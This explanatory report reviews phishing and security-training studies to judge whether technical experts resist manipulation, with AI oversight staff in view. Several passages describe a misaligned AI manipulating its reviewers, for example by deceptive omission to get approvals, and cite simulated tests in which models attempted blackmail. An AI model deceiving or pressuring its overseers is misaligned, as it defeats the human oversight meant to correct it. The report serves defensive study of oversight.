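# Are technical experts resistant to manipulation, and what this implies for AI oversight staff

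## Who oversees AI systems, and what manipulation and expertise mean

AI oversight means testing artificial intelligence systems, reviewing what they do, approving their requests, deciding whether to release them, and controlling access that could be used to weaken their safeguards. Oversight staff are mostly technical experts, such as machine-learning researchers, software engineers and security specialists. Many organisations assume that this expertise makes staff hard to manipulate.

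Manipulation means getting someone to act against their own or their organisation's interests by deception, exploitative persuasion, inducement or threat. Security specialists call it social engineering when the aim is to gain access to systems, premises or information. Phishing, the form researchers have measured most, uses fraudulent messages to get recipients to click a link, log in to a false site, run a file or disclose something. There is much better evidence on whether experts resist phishing than on the broader question of whether they resist manipulation.

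### The jobs in AI oversight

Companies increasingly run AI systems as agents, programs that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nobody can read everything the agents do, so software selects a fraction of it for people to review. IT Brief UK reported that an automated monitor at OpenAI watches internal coding agents, and staff from the safety oversight and security incident teams review the sessions it flags. Other reviewers approve or reject an agent's actions before it takes them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sends people those that are irreversible, high-impact, novel or directed outside the organisation. Reviewers therefore see mainly the requests where a mistaken approval would do the most harm. They can also stop an agent, withdraw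 its tools and roll back its work.

Before a release, evaluators measure what a model can do and red-teamers attack it to find weaknesses. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders then reviews the safeguards. Its advice can range from approving deployment to asking for more testing or stronger protection, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leaders may accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a designated Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions.

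Outsiders also help oversee AI systems. METR, an independent evaluator, wrote in its October 2025 review that Anthropic gave it an unredacted report on sabotage risk and let it interview key employees. Governments employ their own testers, for example at the UK AI Security Institute.

The last group can access a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. For this reason, RAND, a US research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company in its 2024 report on securing them.

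| Role | What a manipulator could induce the person to do |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Drop a test, accept weak evidence, or disclose test material in advance |
| Red-teamer | Leave a weakness out of the findings, or pass it to an outsider |
| Reviewer of flagged agent actions | Close an alert as harmless |
| Approver of permissions | Grant access that the task does not need |
| Release decision-maker | Approve a model too early, or waive a safeguard |
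| Holder of access to weights | Copy the weights, or let someone else use the account |
| Government tester | Leak confidential findings, or give an unjustified assurance |

Several of these acts would look like ordinary work. A large file transfer may leave a trace in a log, but a wrongly closed alert resembles an honest mistake, and even the person who closed it may never learn that they were manipulated.

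An insider is someone with authorised access who causes harm with it, knowingly or not, so a person in any of these jobs could become one. This is broader than the everyday sense of the word, which covers only traitors. The US government definition quoted in Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* includes harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and distinguishes cases by how deliberate the act was and how far an outsider directed it. An engineer who sells model weights and an engineer who types a password into a false login page are both insiders, but they call for different defences. Both papers extend the term to AI systems with trusted access, but "insider" without a qualifier still means a person.

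### Who might try

Social engineering does not require a rich or skilled attacker. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, asked security and AI specialists which attacks were feasible for adversaries at five levels of capability. The levels range from roughly one person with some professional skill, several days and $1,000 to a state operation with about a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. The experts judged social engineering feasible at every level, because it succeeds mainly through the defender's human and procedural failures. Twenty people took part in the main workshop, and the question was how someone might steal research techniques. The result is informed opinion about feasibility and is not based on a count of attacks.

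Criminals want money or access they can sell. States may want model weights and technical knowledge, and could spy on AI companies to get them. Competitors could want the same knowledge or a rival's plans. Colleagues can also manipulate reviewers, but are easier to overlook. A product manager might falsely tell a reviewer that everyone else has signed off, perhaps only to meet a launch date.

The remaining possible manipulator is the AI system under review. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) argues that a model working inside the company that built it would have many chances to influence staff, since they give it instructions, read its output and ask its advice. In simulated tests, models have already attempted blackmail. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report counts manipulation of an organisation's decision-making as a form of sabotage.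 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but its examples are influence operations and election interference, which target the public rather than the staff who check the model.

Whether an AI system "intends" to manipulate anyone is a separate dispute. Martin and Mercer warn that a language model can appear deceitful without having intent comparable to a human's. This makes little practical difference to a reviewer deciding on a request, since a misleading explanation can lead to a wrong approval either way. Unlike an employee who receives a phishing email and can delete it unread, a reviewer has to read what the agent wrote as part of the job.

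### Deception, exploitative persuasion, and inducement or threat

Deception influences what someone does by giving them a false belief. Dassanayake and colleagues count both false statements and selective omission as deception. An agent could deceive using only true statements, for example by asking for permission to delete old log files without mentioning that an investigation still needs them.

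Exploitative persuasion works on emotion, social ties or habits of thought, and it does not have to create a false belief. For example, a colleague might tell a hesitant evaluator that another week of testing will lose the whole team its bonus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips, peer pressure, and making people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the manipulator's. That last tactic deserves attention wherever a reviewer already relies on an AI system to explain the system's own work.

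The definition of manipulation has to exclude honest argument, because staff whom no evidence could persuade would be useless as overseers. Dassanayake and colleagues, however, include "rational persuasion" in their classification because a misaligned system could use sound-looking reasons for a harmful end. The test is whether the reasons are relevant and reasonably complete, though the same researchers concede that in practice persuasion and selective omission can look just like helpful assistance.

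Inducement and threat change what a person stands to gain or lose. For example, an intermediary might offer an engineer money for a copy of the weights, or threaten to publish something embarrassing. The engineer may understand the situation perfectly and still give in. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, or family or romantic ties to its staff, which would be unnecessary if expertise alone kept their judgement unbiased.

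### Four kinds of expertise

"Expert" covers at least four things that studies and managers often treat as one. General technical skill is the ability to program, run computer systems or train models. Security knowledge is an understanding of how attacks work and what they look like. Subject knowledge is familiarity with what a message is about, such as how the company announces changes to its holiday rules. Practice at detecting deceit comes from questioning people and later learning who lied, as a fraud investigator does. A brilliant machine-learning researcher may have only general technical skill.

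Studies of phishing suggest that general technical skill offers little protection. *Phishing, Personality Traits and Facebook* (2013) found no correlation between computer expertise and the ability to detect email attacks. *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) found no significant relationship between susceptibility and either years of internet experience or self-reported IT knowledge. Both studies asked people about their own skill, which is a crude measure, and neither establishes whether professional engineers are more resistant.

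*Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) found that students with cyber training were less susceptible to phishing, but those who reported more knowledge and awareness of phishing were more susceptible. The researchers had no convincing explanation. They noted that the survey came after the phishing message, so being fooled may have taught the victims about phishing. They also suspected that people who fell for it overrate what they know. The finding is more a reason for caution about questionnaires than evidence that knowledge makes people more susceptible.

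People who know a subject can be more vulnerable to scams involving it. *Why people fall victim to scams*, a University of Exeter summary of research for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, found that victims often knew more than average about the field of the scam (quoted in Schneier, 2009, *The Psychology of Being Scammed*). People with experience of legitimate lotteries, for example, seemed more likely to fall for a fake one. Victims also reported putting more mental effort into analysing the offer than non-victims did. The research covered consumers, and an interest in lotteries may explain both the knowledge and the temptation. Still, the results suggest that knowledgeable and careful people can be fooled too.

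### Why knowledge might protect, and why it might not

Technical expertise may protect against manipulation because someone who knows how a system works has more chances to notice a false detail, such as an odd web address, a request no real administrator would make, or an agent's explanation that does not match its log. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) found that background knowledge helped in most of the studies that asked people to tell fraudulent emails or websites from genuine ones. When the six studies with usable figures were pooled, more knowledge was associated with lower susceptibility, but the result (p = 0.051) fell just short of the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. The effect is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is thin.

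But people doing a sorting task are told in advance that some of the messages are false, and nobody gives them that warning at work. *Phishing, Personality Traits and Facebook* raised the possibility that people fall for phishing because they are focused on the prize and don't consider that the message might be an attack. If so, an expert could score well on a quiz and still click on a phishing link when busy, because they didn't think to apply what they knew.

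The main argument that expertise does not protect people is that many attacks exploit trust, haste, loyalty or need, which technical knowledge does not counter. Overconfidence may also contribute. The Pakistani study suggested it as one possible reason why susceptibility persists, but did not measure it. Experts with valuable access are also attractive targets. An engineer who is half as likely as a colleague to fall for any one attempt, but faces four times as many, will on average be fooled twice as often.

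Both accounts can be true of the same person. Knowledge should help most against deception about matters the expert understands and has reason to check, and least against an open bribe, which involves no false claim to detect.

### How to read a susceptibility rate

Phishing tests produce three main figures. The click rate is the share of recipients who follow the link. The credential submission rate is the share who then enter a username and password, which is usually a more serious failure. The reporting rate is the share who tell the security team. One person can count toward all three, and a prompt report is useful even from someone who clicked, because the team can then block the message for everyone else.

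A click rate is hard to interpret without knowing the lure, the story that the message tells. The same engineers might ignore a clumsy lottery prize but click in large numbers on a believable notice about holiday rules. A claim about expertise also needs a comparison group of non-experts who receive the same message at about the same time, through the same email filters. It must also be clear which people the rate covers. In the student experiment, people who answered the survey had clicked at a higher rate than people who opened the email, perhaps because the commotion over the test influenced who replied.

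Oversight teams are often small, so their measured click rates are imprecise. If two members of a team of 20 click a phishing link, the rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Even a low rate may leave a team vulnerable when an attacker needs only one success. If 50 people each have an independent 4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. Halving the individual rate to 2% lowers that only to about 64%.

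Click rates are weak evidence of how reviewers handle an AI agent's requests. As a closer equivalent, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes slipping known-bad outputs into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also proposes having people judge real past cases with ample time, then comparing their verdicts with what reviewers catch under a normal workload, a comparison that click rates alone don't provide.

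Controlled experiments are the best way to test whether expertise or training makes a difference, but ethics and cost keep the stakes low. Red-team exercises, in which authorised attackers test an organisation's defences, can show that a determined attacker can get in, but not how often this would happen elsewhere. Incident reports show that attacks have fooled real experts, but they seldom include the number of experts who refused. Espionage case files give the most detail on motive and slow recruitment, but they cover only people who were caught. Martin and Mercer argue that organisations tend to underestimate insider activity because the most capable insiders may never be discovered.

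## Phishing experiments that compare technical staff with others

Researchers have tested whether technical people resist phishing by sending them and others the same false message without warning. Technical students did better than other students, but IT staff did no better than their colleagues at one company and worse at another. In every case, many technical people fell for a well-chosen lure.

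### Messages from strangers and friends

In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tested Indiana University students aged 18 to 24, whose friends they had identified from social networking sites. They sent 487 students a message that seemed to come from a friend. A control group of 94 received the same message from an invented stranger with a university email address. The message linked to a site whose address clearly did not belong to the university. The researchers counted students as fooled only if they entered a working university username and password there. The message fooled 349 students (72%) when it seemed to come from a friend and 15 (16%) when it came from the stranger.

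Technology majors, who studied computer science, informatics or cognitive science, were the least vulnerable group overall. None of those in the control group, who got the message from a stranger, logged in, but 36% of those who got it from an apparent friend did. None of the 17 science majors in the control group logged in either, but 80% (77 of 96) gave their passwords when the message seemed to come from a friend, the highest rate for any major.

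This suggests that knowledge stops crude lures better than trusted ones. The false web address was equally visible in both versions, and Jagatic and colleagues concluded that the social context led people to overlook such clues. But the control samples are too small to show much. When none of 17 people fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0 to about 20%, which includes the 16% rate for the whole control group. The 94 control students fell into six categories of major, so the technology group was probably small too. Differences between majors were not statistically significant in the control group and were barely significant (p = 0.05) among students whose email appeared to come from a friend. The researchers also chose students who had disclosed a lot about themselves online, so 72% may be too high for students in general.

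After the researchers revealed the test, they invited comments on a blog, which drew 440 posts in three days. Nobody admitted to falling for the message, and many said they never would. Asking experts whether they could be fooled is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

### Three lures, three colleges

*Phishing in an Academic Community* gives a better comparison because its groups were larger. The researchers sent each of three emails to 450 students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, 150 from each of its three colleges. One email was a fake PayPal bill, another offered a $100 gift card linked to a campus festival, and the third threatened to close the student's account. All three contained deliberate mistakes, and the PayPal link passed through an address containing "thisisnotmalware".

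The table shows the share of students who clicked, among those who opened each email.

| College | PayPal bill | Gift card | Account closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and Information Technology | 20% | 74% | 22% |
| Natural and Mathematical Sciences | 55% | 83% | 49% |
| Arts, Humanities and Social Sciences | 74% | 95% | 68% |

Engineering and IT students clicked least every time, and the differences between colleges are far too large to be due to chance. But their advantage depended heavily on the lure. They clicked at the same rate when offered a gift card as arts students did when sent a false bill.

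Tracking software recorded these figures for everyone who opened an email. The findings on cyber training and claimed knowledge come from a later survey. Trained students clicked less, as did members of cyber clubs and scholarship programmes. But 80% of those who said they understood phishing had clicked, compared with 42% of those who were only aware of it and 28% of those who were unaware of it.

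The survey design cannot support that last result. Victims may have learned about phishing from being fooled. Also, only 39% of the students who opened an email answered the survey, with response rates of about 46% among clickers and 28% among non-clickers. For the account-closure email, the rates were 61% and 17%.

The mix of lures is another problem because it could produce a link between knowledge and clicking even if knowledge made nobody more vulnerable. Nearly half the respondents had received the gift card email, which caught the most people and prompted public warnings about phishing across campus. Those students were probably more likely than the others both to have clicked and to know what phishing was.

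The figures by college show how misleading the survey sample could be. Among all students who opened an email, about 39% of engineering and IT students clicked, compared with 79% of arts students, averaged across the three lures. Among survey respondents, the figures were 65% and 80%, a gap less than half as large.

The finding that trained students clicked less comes from the same flawed sample, but it agrees better with other research. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 45 studies and found broad agreement that people who know more about phishing detect it better. Many of these studies asked participants to manage or judge a set of prepared emails. Zhuo and colleagues warn that such a task puts some people on their guard and may make others less careful because nothing is at stake.

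### IT staff at work

Workplace experiments are closer to the situation of oversight staff. *Insight from a large-scale phishing study* (Connor, 2022) describes a test in which the security company F-Secure sent one of four phishing emails to each of 82,402 people in four organisations. The most effective email was a false internal message that threatened employees' annual leave. Two of the organisations, a finance company and a retailer according to ITPro's *IT staff fail phishing tests more often than non-technical workers*, had departments for IT and for DevOps, the work of building and running software systems.

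At the finance company, 26% of DevOps staff and 24% of IT staff clicked, compared with 25% of all employees. At the retailer, 30% of DevOps staff and 21% of IT staff clicked, compared with 11% of all employees. Connor concluded that general IT literacy does not reduce susceptibility.

The finance result supports this conclusion, but the retail result is harder to interpret. Many retail employees work in shops and may seldom read company email, which would lower the overall click rate even if they are no better at spotting phishing. Connor's summary gives percentages without the number of people in each department, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

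F-Secure recorded clicks rather than logins, which may make technical staff look worse than they are, because some of them open suspicious links to inspect them. *How Non-Experts Try to Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, by Nthala and Wash, describes a university experiment in which IT security staff clicked test links that participants had reported to them. Alarming results also help F-Secure sell its security services. The evidence that the technical staff did worse than their colleagues is therefore weak, but this doesn't show that they were safer.

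Technical staff were not especially good at reporting the emails either. In one organisation, IT ranked third and DevOps sixth among nine departments. In the other, DevOps came twelfth and IT fifteenth of sixteen.

A reporting button in the email program seems to have made much more difference. Staff reported 47% of the messages in the organisation where everyone had the button, and 13% in an organisation without it. In a third organisation, where only two groups had the button, those groups reported 44% of the messages and everyone else reported 11%. This comparison within a single organisation is more convincing, although Connor does not suggest that the two groups were chosen at random.

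More recent work has not filled the gap. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) tested more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same owner over a year, using 31 messages. The most successful was a fake notification from Jira, a program that software teams use to track tasks. It fooled 36% of recipients, while the next most successful message fooled 12.5% and an alert that the recipient's details had appeared on the dark web fooled nobody.

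Tóth and colleagues assigned employees to 30 groups at random and did not analyse results by job, so their data cannot show that engineers fall for messages that look like their own work. Only two groups received the Jira message, probably fewer than 90 people in all. The study also excluded the IT security department and anyone else who knew what the tests would contain, so it provides no evidence about security professionals.

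Tóth and colleagues note that an earlier ETH Zurich experiment on more than 14,000 employees did find a correlation between computer skills and susceptibility. GitLab, a software company, has phished its own employees, but it did not design the exercise to compare technical staff with others. The F-Secure figures are therefore the closest available comparison for working engineers, despite their weaknesses.

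### How experts become suspicious

People can notice that a message is strange and still obey it. EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness* describes a spring 2004 exercise in which the US Military Academy at West Point sent a fake email to 512 randomly selected cadets. An invented colonel told them there was a problem with their grade report and asked them to follow a link. His office was supposedly on the seventh floor of a building that cadets visited fairly often and that had no seventh floor. Even so, 80% clicked the link. Among first-year cadets the rate was 90%, despite four hours of computer security instruction.

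One cadet explained that the email "looked suspicious but it was from an Army colonel". The academy later repeated the exercise on nearly all its cadets, using different messages. Dodge and Ferguson report in *Using Phishing for User Email Security Awareness* that most of those who failed said afterwards that they had found the emails odd but responded anyway.

The West Point study had no technical comparison group, and the academy's culture of obedience is unusual. The email also arrived three weeks before the end of the semester, when cadets were anxious about grades. The lure and its timing are more likely explanations for the first exercise's high failure rate than the small sample, which Dodge and Ferguson thought was probably the reason. A random sample of 512 has a margin of error of only about 3.5 percentage points.

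In *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, Wash (2020) interviewed 21 IT experts about phishing emails they had correctly identified in their own inboxes. The experts were university IT staff, according to Jisc's *How to become an expert phish-spotter* (2020). They began like most people, by assuming that the email was real and working out what the sender wanted from them, as Wash later explained in Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021). They did not start by checking web addresses.

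While doing this, the experts noticed small discrepancies. A bank might have put account details in an email instead of sending the usual notice to log in and read a message. A busy executive might have written without any typos, or a colleague might have emailed about something they hadn't first mentioned in person. Each of these has an innocent explanation, and at this point the experts were only uncomfortable.

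As the experts noticed more discrepancies, they felt a growing need for another explanation. Then something in the message, usually a link they were supposed to click, reminded them of phishing. They became suspicious only then, and looked for technical details that could settle whether the email was phishing. Once they had an answer, they deleted the email or reported it.

Technical knowledge therefore helps most late in the process, when the recipient checks the message. An expert who can expose a false web address in seconds won't do so if nothing prompts a check. A well-made message may contain too few discrepancies to cause concern, or the recipient may find an innocent explanation for each one. Even a recipient who feels uneasy may not check the message if nothing brings phishing to mind.

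Nthala and Wash found that suspicion can fail in this way among non-experts. They sent 31 university employees outside IT a fake email from the IT department and interviewed them a few days later. One employee, whom they call Alice, noticed that the sender's address was unfamiliar but decided that IT had probably set up a special address, as her own department had once done. The link worried her too, but she had recently argued with her boss about failing to act on an email, and she clicked it and completed the survey.

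Of the 31 participants, 16 tried to log in on the false page, yet only six people remembered the login page when interviewed. Nthala and Wash argue that people did not think about logging in because it was a routine step on the way to the task. One participant became suspicious just after logging in. He reviewed what he had done for anything dangerous, but did not remember entering his password. Experts also log in many times a day, so the same could happen to them, but this experiment did not test that.

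The difference between experts and others may be smaller than their technical skills suggest. Wash, Nthala and Rader (2021) surveyed 297 people without technical expertise about a suspicious email they remembered. *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection* reports that the respondents' accounts had much in common with those of experts. Non-experts could also use knowledge that an IT department lacks, such as whether they had been expecting the message, and they could ask the supposed sender about it. Wash wrote in Route Fifty that the difficulty for most people was remembering that phishing exists. Those who were good at spotting it tended to know stories about specific incidents.

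Neither the expert interviews nor the survey can show how often a phishing message got past someone without ever seeming wrong, which is the kind of failure that matters most. Wash asked experts about emails they had caught, and Wash and colleagues excluded 315 otherwise qualified people from the survey because they could not remember a suspicious email. The interviews describe how experts detect phishing when they succeed, but they don't give a success rate.

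If Wash's account is right, reviewers of AI agents lack a warning sign that email users have. A link with a request to act can remind an email user of phishing, but a reviewer expects a request to act in every item in an approval queue. None of these studies tested reviewers, but the comparison suggests that they need some other prompt to start checking, since their technical skill will not provide one.

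### From individual risk to team risk

Even if expertise lowers each person's risk, a team can still be easy to breach. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of falling for a message, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a team of 30 with a 5% risk each, this is about 79%, and halving each person's risk lowers it only to about 53%.

For the team's risk to fall to 10%, each person's risk would have to fall to about 0.35%, or one failure in 285 messages. Only two of the 31 messages that Tóth and colleagues tried had a success rate that low. Even at a 10% risk per attempt, an attacker who made twelve separate attempts over a year would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

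The formula assumes everyone is equally vulnerable, which is unlikely. *Not All Victims Are Created Equal* (Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs, 2024) compared people at a university who repeatedly fell for test phishing emails with those who did not. The repeat clickers checked email more often but spent less time working online. They also had a lower "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

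Unequal risk slightly raises the chance of at least one failure in the team. If five members each have a 25% risk and the other 25 each have a 1% risk, the average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one failure rises from 79% to about 82%. Unequal risk is also easier to reduce if the organisation can identify the five. Lowering their risk to 1% would cut the team's risk to about 26%. Identifying them may be difficult in a small oversight team, because a few test emails are not enough to distinguish a vulnerable person from an unlucky one.

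The assumption of independence is even more doubtful, because everyone may receive the same lure. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which the email version that threatened their course registration drew clicks from 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all eight versions. If half of all lures fool no one and the other half fool each person with a probability of 10%, the average individual risk is again 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen lure catches someone in a team of 30 is only about 48%. An attacker who knows which lures work can raise that chance to about 96%.

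Reporting a phishing email can reduce the team's risk if the warning reaches others before they open the message, but there is little time. Connor found that in the first five minutes after delivery, people who fell for the email outnumbered those who reported it by more than three to one. Reports overtook clicks only after about half an hour. At the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, organisers of student events warned students about the gift card email within a few hours, but most of the victims had already clicked by then.

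The calculation applies when one person's mistake is enough for an attack to succeed, for example when any of 30 accounts would give the attacker access to the same confidential test results. It overstates the danger when the attacker must fool one particular person, or several people in turn. The effect of team size therefore depends partly on how the organisation divides access and authority.

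## Controlled trials of security training

Organisations usually try to lower each person's risk through training. In embedded training, a common method, the organisation sends its own staff simulated phishing emails and immediately shows teaching material to anyone who falls for one. To test this, researchers train a random selection of employees, leave others untrained, and send both groups the same messages. In the largest such trials, training helped slightly, made no measurable difference or did slight harm. None of them gives separate results for technical experts.

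### The UC San Diego Health trial

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Between January and October 2023, employees received one simulated phishing email in each of eight months. The trial used ten different emails, and employees failed a test if they clicked the link.

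The medical centre randomly divided employees into five groups of about 3,950. Members of the control group who clicked an email saw only an error page. Those in the other groups saw one of four kinds of training: a page of general tips, an interactive exercise about a sample email, or a version of either one adapted to the email the employee had just clicked.

Across the ten emails, the average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the control group. UC San Diego's summary of the trial, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, rounds this to 2%, which is easily mistaken for a relative reduction. In relative terms, training lowered the odds of clicking by about 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%).

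The choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. The table gives the rates for six of the ten emails, with a simple average for the four training groups.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Stolen login details | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Speeding fine | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
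| Holiday and sick leave policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The 1.7-point figure is an average over everyone in the training groups, including people who had not seen the training because they had not yet clicked on anything. The effect on those who had seen it must have been larger. But the small average across all staff is the relevant figure for an organisation deciding whether to pay for such a programme.

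Embedded training is also slow to reach people. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the eight months. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth, so passing several tests did not show that someone was safe.

Most employees who reached the training ignored it. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Browser settings that blocked the timer may explain some of the visits recorded as lasting zero seconds. Employees completed repeat sessions about as often as first ones, so boredom with repeated training does not seem to explain the low completion rate.

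In the interactive groups, people who had completed at least one exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than people who had opened an exercise without finishing it. Completing the exercise may not have caused the difference, because employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. If careful people were simply more likely to finish the training, those who finished the static pages should also have done better, and they did not. However, employees could finish a static page by scrolling down and pressing a button, whereas the interactive exercise required them to answer every question, so finishing it may have been a better sign of a careful person. Ho and colleagues accept that self-selection could explain the result. Even if training caused the whole difference, an email that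 fooled 30% of people would still fool about 26%.

The medical centre also required an annual security course, with videos and quizzes that focused heavily on phishing. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The timing was not random, but it depended mainly on when people had joined, so this is reasonable evidence that the course had little lasting effect.

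The workforce included IT staff as well as doctors, nurses and administrators, but Ho and colleagues did not break down the results by job.

### A trial in which training did harm

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an earlier and longer trial, which researchers at ETH Zurich ran with a company whose businesses included logistics, finance and IT services. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs inside an attached document). The other half saw no training.

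Employees in the training half did something dangerous 2,730 times, and those in the untrained half did so 2,155 times. Each half received about 59,000 emails, so the failure rates were about 4.6% and 3.7%. The gap in clicks was also about 0.9 percentage points. Training therefore raised the failure rate here by about half as much as it lowered it at UC San Diego Health.

A questionnaire suggested a possible reason. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought it meant the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the IT department had just saved them from a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative. Nobody had to read the training page, and the trial did not test compulsory training.

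Warnings above the emails worked much better. Employees who received no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group with a short warning clicked 1,427 times. A third group, whose warnings listed the reasons for suspicion, clicked 1,289 times, which was not significantly fewer than with the short warning. The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The company added these warnings only to its test emails, so employees could learn that a warning always meant a fake, whereas a real filter would also flag some harmless messages.

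Employees as a group also detected attacks quickly. About 10% of the reports of a test email arrived within five minutes of its delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

The trial bears indirectly on expertise because the researchers grouped employees by how they used computers at work. Those who mostly used one specialised program, such as shop staff with a sales system, fell for the most test emails. Office workers who used computers all day did not do significantly better than people who rarely used them, such as team leaders in logistics. The type of computer use therefore predicted risk better than the amount. But office workers reported 22% of the test emails, compared with 10% for those who rarely used computers and 8% for those who mostly used one program.

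These categories are based on people's jobs, not their measured skill, and the office group combined IT staff with marketers and accountants. Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies of specialised IT workers, such as software firms. Most AI companies fit that description, so the results may not apply to them.

### Reminders and explanations

A training page tells people that they have been fooled and explains how to avoid it next time. Two other trials suggest that the explanation adds little beyond telling people they were fooled.

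In *Going Spear Phishing* (2014), Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues sent three simulated phishing emails to 1,359 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC. Everyone who clicked on an email saw a notice that it was a phishing message, and four of the five groups also saw an explanation of its warning signs. Among people who clicked on the first email, 34% of those who saw the explanation clicked on the second, compared with 36% of those who saw only the notice. The difference was not statistically significant.

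Many employees probably did not read the explanation. The typical visit in the third round lasted about half a minute, and a small timing test suggested that reading the whole page took more than a minute. Some employees closed the page immediately because they feared it was part of the attack. Caputo and colleagues also suggest that any benefit may have faded between emails, which were about three to four months apart. They had adapted the teaching material from experiments on students in which its effect appeared to last at least 28 days.

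Because both groups received a notice, this trial cannot show whether the notice itself helped. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) addressed that question with a control group whose members were not told when they failed. The trial sent three emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. One group saw a normal training page after entering a password on the false site. Another saw no training page, but anyone who failed received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training.

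Among employees who failed at least one test, 7.9% of the control group (about ten people) failed all three, compared with 0.7% of the training page group (about one person) and 1.5% of the warning email group (about two people). With so few people, the exact percentages are unreliable. In the full comparison, the training page and warning email groups both entered passwords significantly less often than the control group, with no significant difference between them. Employees who received warning emails clicked on fewer links than those who saw the training page.

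Lain and colleagues concluded that training works mainly as a reminder that phishing exists. Their interviews with 20 employees who had failed at least two of the three tests support this. These employees knew the usual warning signs but were busy or not thinking about phishing. One described working through email as "Next, next, next". The few who had read the training page said they learned nothing new from it.

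The warning emails also contained a threat and involved the manager, which weakens the evidence for reminders. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested a plain reminder. Their account could explain why the 2021 trial found no benefit, since its emails were about two months apart and a reminder's effect may last only 10 to 30 days, but it does not explain why training did harm.

### People who fail repeatedly

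Organisations often reserve extra training for people who keep failing. In the 2024 trial, compulsory training after a second failure made no significant difference. However, only about 20 people in the group analysed had failed that often, so the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit.

Some people fail repeatedly by chance. In the trial by Caputo and colleagues, 11% of employees clicked on all three emails and 22% clicked on none. If everyone had been equally likely to click on each email, about 7% would still have clicked on all three and 17% on none. People did differ in susceptibility, but much less than labels such as "all-clicker" imply.

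*Breaking Bad Email Habits* examines this over a longer period, using records of 17 phishing tests on 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one test had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who had not. The researchers estimated that most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. Clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

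Everyone who clicked was sent to a training page, so the study could not separate the effect of training from the effect of having clicked, and the result does not prove that the page did harm. It suggests that an organisation should not expect one failure and a short lesson to stop a susceptible employee from clicking again. Employees who fail repeatedly may need better technical protection or a different workload.

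### Compulsory lessons at a financial technology company

Employees paid little attention to the training pages, so they might still benefit if they actually took the lessons. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training at an American financial technology company. They assigned about 6,000 employees to video lectures with a quiz, and another 6,000 to the same lectures followed by interactive exercises in spotting suspicious emails. A control group of 462 had no training until after the test. Everyone in the analysis had completed their part of the trial, and each received one phishing email within three months of the training.

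The click rate was 10.6% after lectures alone, 10.4% after lectures and exercises, and 9.8% without training. Reporting rates were also close, at 9.5%, 9.9% and 8.9%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

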